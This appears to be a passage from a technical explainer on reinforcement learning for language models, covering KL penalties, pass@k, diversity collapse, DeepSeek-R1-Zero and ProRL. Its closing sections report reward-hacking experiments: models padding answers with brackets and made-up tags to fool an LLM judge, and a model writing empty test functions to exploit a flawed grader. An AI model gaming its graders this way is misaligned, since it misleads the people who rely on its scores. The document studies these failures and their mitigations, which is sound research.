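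Staying close to human play helps much more when a good result depends on what others expect. In driving, for example, keeping to the left or the right works as long as everyone does the same. The driving policies in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* were rewarded for reaching their destination and penalised for crashing or leaving the road, but the reward didn't specify which side of the road to use. The team tested the policies, with and without the KL penalty towards human driving mentioned earlier, in traffic replayed from recorded human trips.

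| Training | Human driving data | Collisions at fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no penalty | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With half an hour of human driving, the penalty cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The share of trips completed safely hardly changed, at 96.8% with the penalty and 96.7% without it, because the penalised cars also left the road about twice as often. The replayed cars could not react to the policy's driving, whereas real drivers might have braked or given way, so the test shows whether a policy fits in with what people did on those trips. Ten minutes of human data was too little, because although at-fault collisions still fell, to 1.4%, collisions of all kinds rose from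 2.7% to 3.9%.

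## Does reinforcement learning take a language model beyond what its base model would try?

The Diplomacy and driving programs stayed near human behaviour because their developers penalised departures from it. A language model may stay near its starting point even without a penalty, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. If training just makes some of the base model's answers more frequent, the results should remain fairly familiar. Researchers disagree about whether training does more than that.

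### Rewards from an automatic checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to the others. Training then makes the correct answers more likely.

A common version, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. If the group's rewards have average m and standard deviation s, an answer with reward r gets the weight (r − m)/s. If one answer out of eight is correct, m is 0.125 and s is 0.33, so the correct answer gets a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

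This happens often with hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer less than 1% of the time. After 20 passes through the training problems, the chance of at least one success is about 15%, assuming the model's success rate on the problem hasn't changed.

The random noise that helped AlphaGo Zero try unlikely moves is less useful for text, because any legal Go move leads to a playable position while most random changes to a proof produce nonsense. For this reason, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the base model's prior both helps and limits training. It lets the model earn some reward from the start, but answers far from the prior are mostly invalid, so training pushes the model back towards what it already does.

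### Counting success over many attempts

The usual test of whether RL has added anything is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each independent attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, pass@256 is about 23%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k with a large k shows which problems a model can solve if given many attempts. For a whole benchmark, researchers average pass@k over the problems.

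RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises this to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But the base model has the higher average once each model gets 14 attempts per problem. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

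A model can also succeed by guessing when k is large. Many of these studies use the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing gives p = 0.001 and the same pass@256 of 23%. With 8,192 guesses, it would find almost every answer. Guessing is much less likely to produce a program that passes a set of tests.

### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RL-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of university-level science problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. The team found the same pattern in programming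 and in problems with images, though most of the starting models in those tests had already been trained to follow instructions.

They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training with GRPO. The table gives its results on competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
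| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later.

Yue and colleagues also listed the problems each model solved, because averages don't show whether the trained model solves different ones. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model hadn't solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find, and that its reasoning remains bounded by the base model's.

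Their own results include exceptions. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with six RL algorithms, all six versions slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on MATH500, an easier benchmark. The version trained with Reinforce++ also scored higher than the base model on the competition problems, 69.7% to 69.1%. These differences are small, but the base model's lead over several of the other versions is also small.

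### What a reward can do to a prior

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the base model's limit is practical rather than absolute. Every correct answer has a nonzero probability, but many are so unlikely that no realistic number of attempts would produce them.

Wu and colleagues also derive the policy that RL would reach if it optimized its objective exactly, with a reward of 1 or 0 and a KL penalty towards the base model. This policy has the form from the first chess example, p(a) · exp(r(a)/β). Every correct answer has the same reward, so training would multiply the probability of each by the same factor, and pass@k could not fall for any k.

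A reward that checks only the result does not favor an unusual solution over an equally correct familiar one. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and 99% of its correct answers use a textbook method while 1% use an unusual one. If ideal training raises the success rate to 50%, both methods become 500 times as likely, and the textbook method is still 99 times as common as the unusual one.

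Real training learns from samples, so it reinforces common correct answers more often than rare ones, and the common ones take a growing share. Researchers call the result diversity collapse. In the example, the unusual method would probably disappear, much as each AlphaZero run settled on one of two good replies to the Ruy Lopez. RL would then leave the model closer to the familiar method than the base model was.

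People often describe this as sharpening, but the word has two meanings. In the literal sense, sharpening raises each probability to a power α and rescales, which favours the base model's most likely answers. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, the right one 30% and another wrong one 10%, sharpening with α = 4 raises the more common wrong answer to 94%. A checker would instead reward the right answer.

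*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared two rewards in the same RL set-up, training models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with either a checker or the base model's own probability for the answer. With the checker, Qwen2.5-3B reached 66.9% on MATH500. With the base model's probability, it peaked at 63.5% and fell to 19.6% by the end of training, because it drifted towards short texts, which tend to be the most probable. The checker's advantage was more consistent on harder competition problems.

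RL with a checker therefore does more than push a model towards its most typical answer. But Mittal and colleagues measured accuracy on a single attempt, so their results don't rule out that the base model could have found the right answers with enough attempts.

### Problems gained and problems lost

Wu and colleagues compared results question by question, counting a question as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts in mathematics and usually 1,024 or 2,048 elsewhere.

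| Trained model | Parameters | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The larger models lost a smaller share, but they were also trained differently, so size may not be the reason. With this many attempts, the AIME questions provide almost no evidence of reasoning, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their checks cover only the final answer.

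These comparisons also don't start from models trained only on human data. All the models in the table except Phi-4 began as copies of Qwen models that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained with RL. If one of them stays close to its starting point, it stays close to a mixture of human writing and DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

In June 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues offered a different interpretation of such losses in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts per problem each time. If one of the eight attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8. At that rate, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion, so more training on that problem can't noticeably improve its pass@256. But it can still make rare solutions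 to other problems less likely.

In their run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training went into problems the model had nearly mastered. On average across Minerva and OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues argue that a falling average can hide real gains. Their base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of 976 problems not used in training. The trained model could solve 70 of those 265 after two epochs and 38 after 20. By then, it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems the base model had solved.

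Some of these gains are luck. If a problem's success rate never changed and there was one success across the two sets of 256 attempts, that success would fall in the later set half the time. Five successes would all fall in the later set only 3% of the time. Of the 38 problems gained by the end, three had at least five correct answers, and one of those had at least ten.

Even when reinforcement learning produces a real gain, the base model may still have been able to find the solution with more attempts. After 256 failures, a success rate of up to about 1.2% is still plausible. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.2% to 3%, the problem can easily move from unsolved to solved, even though the base model would have needed only about 500 attempts on average to solve it.

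The two sides' counts are therefore quite similar, with roughly four problems lost for each one gained in both Chen and colleagues' experiment and ProRL v2. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the small number gained or the larger number lost is better evidence of what RL can do.

Chen and colleagues also tried training only on problems with no success in eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Unlike GRPO, their method gives wrong answers a negative reward even when the whole group fails. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and moves their probability to other answers, including some correct ones that the model has not yet produced. An unsampled solution can therefore become more likely even though it is never directly reinforced. Because the model never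 gets a correct example to copy, where the probability goes depends on how likely it already was to give each of the other answers.

The filter also lets in many problems that the base model can already solve. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail it eight times in a row about 66% of the time. A refined version of the method, which gives most weight to problems with few or no successes, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, the change was between zero and 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues ran each method once, on one model, so these small differences are weak evidence.

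### How rare solutions disappear

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning mainly reduces success on problems that the base model rarely solves in one attempt but would often solve within 256. If the success rate is 1%, a group of eight attempts has no correct answer 92% of the time, and GRPO then neither rewards nor penalizes those attempts. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same network and make it more confident in general. If this makes the rare solution much less likely before a group includes it, training may never bring it back.

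This explanation fits Chen and colleagues' results, but there are two reasons to be cautious about Zhou's measurements. Zhou's paper reports an average of 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but only 201 overall, which can't both be right if they describe the same test. Its averages for ordinary GRPO over three runs, 25.1% with one attempt and 68.3% with 256, are also identical to Yue and colleagues' results from a single run with different settings. The paper is therefore more useful for explaining how solutions could be lost than for estimating how many are.

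### Getting solutions from a teacher

If a model never finds a solution, developers can show it one. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it had learned to imitate R1's answers. Unlike their RL-trained models, it beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, once by imitation and once by RL. On Minerva, the RL version scored 40.8% with one attempt, and the imitation-trained version scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the imitation-trained version reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the RL version 55.2%.

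Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined training on a teacher's solutions with reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they let the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times to find those it could barely solve or just failed to solve. They then trained it on the teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, and finished with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

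Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models failed to solve 538 evaluation problems in total, and the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these. They left 350 problems unsolved overall, which implies that they failed on 38 that the starting models had solved. The ratio of gains to losses was much better than in the other experiments.

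Some of the gain may come from better formatting or shorter answers. One of the starting models, an 8-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, solved only 15% of MATH500 problems in one attempt, while an older DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 85% in Wu and colleagues' tests. The larger model may have reached its length limit or put its answers where the checker missed them, and a few worked examples would help with both. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when their base model's scores rose after they accepted a correct answer anywhere in its response.

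Even if the gain is real, Cai and colleagues' results do not show that RL can find such solutions alone, because the teacher supplied some of the ideas. Whether those ideas are familiar to people depends on where they came from.

### Tasks that the training text barely covers

New abilities are hard to detect on popular mathematics benchmarks because base models were trained on a lot of similar mathematics. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL*, argue that this explains much of the dispute. Studies of standard mathematics and programming tasks found no gain from reinforcement learning when models had 128 attempts at each problem, while studies of artificial tasks with little coverage in the training text found substantial gains.

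In Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiments, RL raised pass@128 above the base model's only when the original training had left room for improvement and the problems used for RL were at the model's "edge of competence", neither too easy nor out of reach.

A simple calculation suggests how RL can teach a model to combine familiar steps into sequences that its base model would almost never complete. If the base model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves a four-step task in about 0.8% of attempts. A group of eight attempts then contains a success about 6% of the time, which is enough for RL to begin. A ten-step task succeeds about six times in a million attempts, so practice on it alone would almost never earn a reward. But if practice on shorter tasks raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve ten-step tasks 35% of the time. Its chance of solving one at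 least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rises from about 0.15% to nearly 100%, though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

Results on artificial puzzles are mixed. On a hard version of graph colouring, where linked points must get different colours, ProRL solved 96% of problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. In a version with 20 points, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues show, so RL may have made new solutions reachable there. In a task about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems with one attempt and its starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and its starting model solved 40%.

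ProRL used unusually long training and repeatedly updated the reference policy, so its gains on some puzzles may depend on that method. Also, a puzzle that is new to the model may have a standard solution that computer scientists already know.

### A new solution can use an old method

Pass@k records whether an answer is correct, not how the model reached it, so it can reveal little about strategy. One of Yue and colleagues' examples shows this. It comes from a hard AIME problem about a town's 900 residents, who all own candy hearts. Some also own a diamond ring, a set of golf clubs or a garden spade. The problem gives the numbers who own exactly two and exactly three of the four things and asks how many own all four.

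The base model's answer uses inclusion–exclusion, a standard method for counting overlapping groups. After two failed attempts, it reaches the correct answer, 73. Yue and colleagues print this as an example of correct reasoning, but it contains two mistakes. It adds the sizes of the four groups and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the errors cancel.

The model uses a familiar method but makes arithmetic mistakes. RL could make it solve this problem every time just by reducing those mistakes. If the base model had happened to fail all 256 attempts, the improvement would count as new reasoning ability under pass@256, even though the trained model used the same textbook method. A model might also replace a textbook solution with one that no person would think of, and pass@k would not change.

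Yue and colleagues came closer to measuring familiarity by using perplexity, which is e raised to the average value of −ln(probability) per token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 1 means that a model could predict every token with certainty. For each of two AIME problems, they collected 16 answers from a base model and 16 from its trained version. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was about as low as on its own most typical ones, so the trained model's answers to these two problems were typical of what the base model writes.

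But two problems are a very small sample, and an average over a whole answer can hide the step that matters, just as an average over a chess game can hide the move that matters. In a 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.20, lowering one token's probability from one half to 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity only to 1.21.

Varied wording is also a poor sign of varied ideas. After ProRL's training, the model's next-token predictions were more uncertain than its starting model's, so its wording varied more. But its final answers on five mathematics benchmarks varied less, with their entropy falling by about half.

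A better test would compare the methods the models use. Mathematicians could sort correct answers from a base model and its RL-trained version by main idea, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Problems with several known solutions would be especially useful, because pass@k doesn't distinguish between those solutions. If RL mainly makes the model favor methods the base model already uses, the trained model should use fewer methods, nearly all of which also appear in the base model's answers. If RL finds new strategies, some of the trained model's methods should be missing even from a very large sample of the base model's answers.

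## What happens when the penalty for leaving the base model is loosened?

Many developers add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning to keep a language model near its base model. If this penalty keeps the model's solutions familiar, weakening it should produce stranger ones. Developers have weakened it in several ways, and the results depend a lot on how easily the model can exploit flaws in the reward.

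### The best policy under a penalty

With a penalty of strength β, training tries to maximise the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy p:

J(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / p(a) ).

The policy that maximises this is the one used in the first chess example. To see why, define

π*(a) = p(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(a) · exp(r(a)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β · ln(π*(a)/p(a)) + β · ln Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

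J(π) = β · ln Z − β · D(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose a model can give a familiar answer, with a base probability of 0.99 and a reward of 0.5, or an unfamiliar one, with a base probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1. The table shows the best policy for several values of β.

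| β | Probability of the unfamiliar answer | Divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.002 nats |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 0.01 nats |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.17 nats |
| 0.1 | 60% | 2.1 nats |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 4.6 nats |

The model switches abruptly from the familiar answer to the unfamiliar one as β falls. At β = 0.2 it still nearly always gives the familiar answer, and at β = 0.05 it almost never does. The two answers are equally likely at β = 0.109. If the unfamiliar answer had a base probability of one in a million, they would be equally likely at β = 0.036, so an answer ten thousand times rarer needs a penalty only a third as strong. But if its base probability were zero, it would stay at zero for every β.

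The formula also assumes that training uses the reward of every possible answer, but real training uses only the rewards of answers the model has produced. With 16 attempts per question, an answer with a probability of one in a million appears in about one of every 60,000 groups of attempts, and its high reward has no effect until the model produces it.

Another problem is that common software uses the model's own answers to estimate its divergence from the base model, then adjusts the model to lower that estimate without accounting for how each adjustment changes which answers the model will produce. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the version popularised by GRPO therefore pulls the model in a somewhat different direction from the one the objective calls for. Another way of implementing the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise.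 Two teams that report the same β may therefore be restraining their models by quite different amounts. When Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, it did better with a correct version of the penalty than with GRPO's. With both versions, a lower β gave higher accuracy.

### Ways to loosen it

The simplest way to loosen the penalty is to choose a small coefficient, β, or remove the penalty. Mittal and colleagues found that mathematics accuracy was higher and steadier at lower β, and several teams now train without a penalty on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. A small penalty can still help keep training stable, which is a separate matter from keeping the model near familiar strategies. Large training runs often use answers generated by slightly outdated copies of the model. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, this made training unstable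 without a penalty, and a β of 0.005 stabilized it.

Developers can also keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. Over many rounds, this can allow almost any departure from the base model, even if the penalty looks strict in each round. If each round of training reached its optimum, the second round would start from p(a) · exp(r(a)/β) and multiply by the same factor again. After i rounds the result would be p(a) · exp(i · r(a)/β), the same as one round with a penalty of β/i. In the example above, with β at 0.5, the unfamiliar answer's probability would rise from 2.7% after one round to 7%, 17%, 36% and, after five rounds, 60%.

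Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive this equivalence but show that it fails in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model to judge quality. A 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62% of the time with a fixed penalty and 78% when the reference model was regularly replaced, and no single weaker penalty matched that result. Replacement made no difference for one of the four models they tried. They argue that long training between replacements settles the model in regions where small changes barely affect the reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there. If that is right, replacing the reference model does more than loosen the penalty.

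In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) let the reference adapt to each answer. The original model receives the trained model's answer and corrects only its errors. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, the trained model learns to imitate it. An answer that needs no correction is barely constrained. They compared this method with a fixed KL penalty and with no constraint, using a 3-billion-parameter model on dialogue and programming. With the fixed penalty, reward and divergence both levelled off early. With no constraint, reward rose for a while, then dropped suddenly as divergence increased sharply. With the corrections, reward and divergence both kept rising. However, the corrections also gave the model better answers to copy, so the method's advantage may not come only from a looser constraint.

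### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of a loose penalty is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Developers usually train a model on worked examples of human reasoning before reinforcement learning (RL) begins. DeepSeek-AI skipped this step because it hypothesized that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". It applied the RL algorithm GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and rewarded only correct final answers and the use of tags to separate the reasoning from the answer.

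The model trained for 10,400 steps, writing 16 answers to each of 32 questions in every step. The KL penalty had a β of 0.001, and DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. By the formula, even one 400-step round at this β would let a correct answer displace a wrong one that was 10⁴⁰⁰ times as likely under the reference policy. The penalty could slow the model's change within a round, but it could hardly determine where the model ended up.

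On the AIME 2024 competition problems, accuracy with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem 16 times and only its most common answer counted. The answers grew steadily longer. Accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length to about 65,000 tokens, so some of the gain came from the longer limit.

These results are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they may look. R1-Zero started from a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, started from random weights. DeepSeek-AI removed the human demonstrations of reasoning but kept the rest of the human prior. Testing whether demonstrations limit exploration would require training a second copy that had seen them but was otherwise the same. As the disputes over pass@k showed, a rise in single-attempt accuracy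 also doesn't establish whether the base model could have found the same solutions in many attempts.

The reasoning that emerged was also fairly familiar. R1-Zero learned to check its work, reconsider earlier steps and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. RL made these habits much more common without anyone demonstrating them, which is impressive, but people do all of this when they work on hard problems.

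The model's language was less familiar. R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, and its reasoning was hard to read. The base model had learned both languages, and the reward did not depend on which one the model used. For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. During RL, it also added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a separate comparison, this reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek-AI kept it because people prefer readable text.

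The small drop in performance when a model is also rewarded for not mixing languages is a rare direct measurement of the effect of making its reasoning look familiar. It doesn't prove that mixing languages helps a model think, since any second reward gives training another objective and could lower performance. But if mixed-language reasoning had contributed much to R1-Zero's success, discouraging it should have lowered performance more.

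### Longer training with a moving reference

NVIDIA's ProRL project tested whether models would find new solutions if RL went on for much longer. A follow-up report by the same group, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in detail. The team took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 hours of processor time, with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of only 0.0001.

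Even this small penalty eventually hindered training. As the model moved away from the reference policy, the penalty took up a growing share of the training signal and the updates shrank. When the team extended the first run unchanged, its score on a set of programming problems fell sharply. Progress resumed after they replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, and they did the same whenever scores stalled or dropped. But each time they also cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates, and they often changed the training data, the reward or the number of attempts. Updating the reference may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

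When the penalty was removed altogether, the entropy of the model's output collapsed early in training, meaning that the model settled on a narrow range of answers. A penalty with a β of 0.0001 slowed the collapse. It preserved alternative answers long enough for the model to try them during training, much as AlphaGo's human prior gave its search a wider choice of moves. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that teams who do well without a penalty usually start from raw base models, while a model that already reasons coherently has more useful behavior to lose.

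The team also loosened a limit that doesn't involve the reference policy. GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set fraction within one update, often 20%. A token at 50% can then rise to 60%, but a token at 1% only to 1.2%. Raising the limit to 40% lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. In the team's tests, the higher limit gave the best results and slowed the loss of entropy.

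By the end, accuracy had risen by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. The puzzle figure overstates how much the model learned about puzzles, because the starting model failed even simple arithmetic tasks by putting its answers in the wrong kind of brackets, which was easy to correct in training. On several harder kinds of puzzle, including games and visual patterns, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which is close to the zero-probability case in the formula. The team thinks the model lacked basic skills or background knowledge there and may need examples to learn from before RL can help.

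The scores in *Scaling Up RL* average single attempts, so they don't show whether these long runs solve problems that were out of reach before. In Wu and colleagues' count, described earlier, ProRL v2 lost more than three times as many problems as it gained. A loose penalty and a moving reference thus let the model reach a few new solutions but did not stop it from losing old ones.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) attribute such losses to having too few attempts in each group. Because probabilities must add up to one, each update also changes the probabilities of answers outside the group, and correct ones can become less likely. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct options among 128,000, small groups left some correct options less likely than before, while with very large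 groups every correct option became more likely.

The team then took the ProRL v2 model, which had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, and continued training it with either 16 or 512 attempts per problem. With 16, its mathematics scores stayed flat and later fell. With 512, they kept rising, and Liu and colleagues report that the larger groups were also more efficient for the same training time. The penalty was probably not what had stopped the model, since ProRL v2 already replaced its reference policy periodically. Those replacements let the model move away from the base model, but it rarely produced attempts that would take it further.

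### Staying close without any penalty

A model trained without a KL penalty can still end up near its base model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared RL, using GRPO with no KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers from an outside source. Both methods were used to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models had stayed closer to their base models and kept nearly all their skill at other tasks, while the fine-tuned models had often lost much of theirs.

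A toy task of theirs shows why. A network is shown a handwritten digit and must answer with any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose the picture shows a 4 and the network initially gives 30% to "4", 5% to each of the other even digits, and 50% to odd digits. (These figures are invented.) RL rewards every even digit equally. In the ideal case, it removes the odd answers and doubles the probability of each even one, so "4" gets 60% and the others 10% each, a divergence of 0.7 nats from the starting distribution. A network trained to imitate a teacher that always answers "0" ends up at 3 nats. Both networks are right every time, but the imitator moves much further from its starting distribution.

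Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a reward of 1 or 0 finds the policy closest to the starting one among all policies that always succeed. One assumption is that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which isn't generally true of a neural network. Their experiments still support the idea. They compared two training methods that learned from the model's own answers with two that learned from outside answers, and in each pair only one method also learned from mistakes. The methods that used the model's own answers stayed closer to the starting model, while learning from mistakes made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) independently reached the same conclusion, attributing the effect to the model's own fresh answers and not to choices such as the KL term. Imitation also did much less damage when its examples came from a recent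 version of the model.

The closest successful policy can still be far from the base model. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the nearest policy that always solves it is 6.9 nats away, the same distance as always pushing the pawn in the first chess example. RL favors closeness only among solutions that earn the same reward, so when the familiar answers fail and a strange one succeeds, it moves toward the strange one. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only fairly small models and did not study training on answers from outdated copies of the model, which is common in large runs.

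### When the reward can be fooled

Loosening the penalty therefore does little harm and often helps when a problem has a reliable checker. The results differ when a model can earn reward without doing the task. Ackermann and colleagues trained two sizes of model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One came from a fixed rule that compared the final answer with the correct one. The other came from a small language model that judged the response and could see the correct answer. The table gives the true accuracy after training.

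| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, fixed rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, fixed rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The effect of the KL penalty depended on the reward. When the reward came from the fixed rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. When the reward came from the judge, the larger model trained without the penalty became far worse at mathematics than it was before training, and adding the penalty prevented this collapse. Without the penalty, models could get high marks by filling their answers with brackets and made-up formatting tags that disrupted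 the judge's grading.

The last column shows that a model can avoid this without staying near its base model. The gradient penalty discourages solutions whose reward changes sharply with small changes to the network, but it does not limit the distance from the base model. It did best in every row. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could fail if a judge scored a broad region of wrong answers highly, because the reward there would be flat but wrong.

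Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured what is lost by using an ordinary KL penalty to stop this kind of specification gaming. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a deliberately flawed grader. The grader ran a test function that the model could write, so a function that tested nothing earned full marks. They then checked the programs with proper tests.

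| Training | Correct programs | Exploited the grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| RL without a penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| RL with a KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| RL with a penalty only under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The KL penalty completely removed the exploit, but also most of the accuracy gain. The team tested each model under four system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. Averaged over the four, RL without a penalty raised accuracy by 4.5 points and RL with the KL penalty by 0.8. These averages are rough, because accuracy without a penalty varied by up to about six points between runs and didn't improve at all under one prompt.

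According to the formula, a penalty of this strength should not have ruled out the exploit. If full marks count as 1, a β of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the exploit against a failing program by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. On a problem the model could not solve honestly, an exploit with a base probability of one in a million would become far more likely than a failing program. The most likely reason the exploit never appeared is that the penalty slowed training so much that the model did not discover it, though it might have done so in a longer run.

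The method in the last row of the table avoided most of this drawback. Zhao and colleagues trained the model under a prompt that described it as a programmer, but penalised departures from the original model only when it answered under its default prompt. The model exploited the grader in at most 0.2% of cases under any of the four prompts, and its accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points. The team tentatively suggests that habits learned under one prompt tend to spread to others. A penalty under the default prompt would therefore make the exploit rarer everywhere, including in training, so RL would reward it less often. The experiment used one small model and one known loophole. A loophole that the original model already used occasionally would be harder to stop this way, because using it would depart less from that model's normal behaviour.

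## Can an agent stay statistically close to its base model and still act as no human would?

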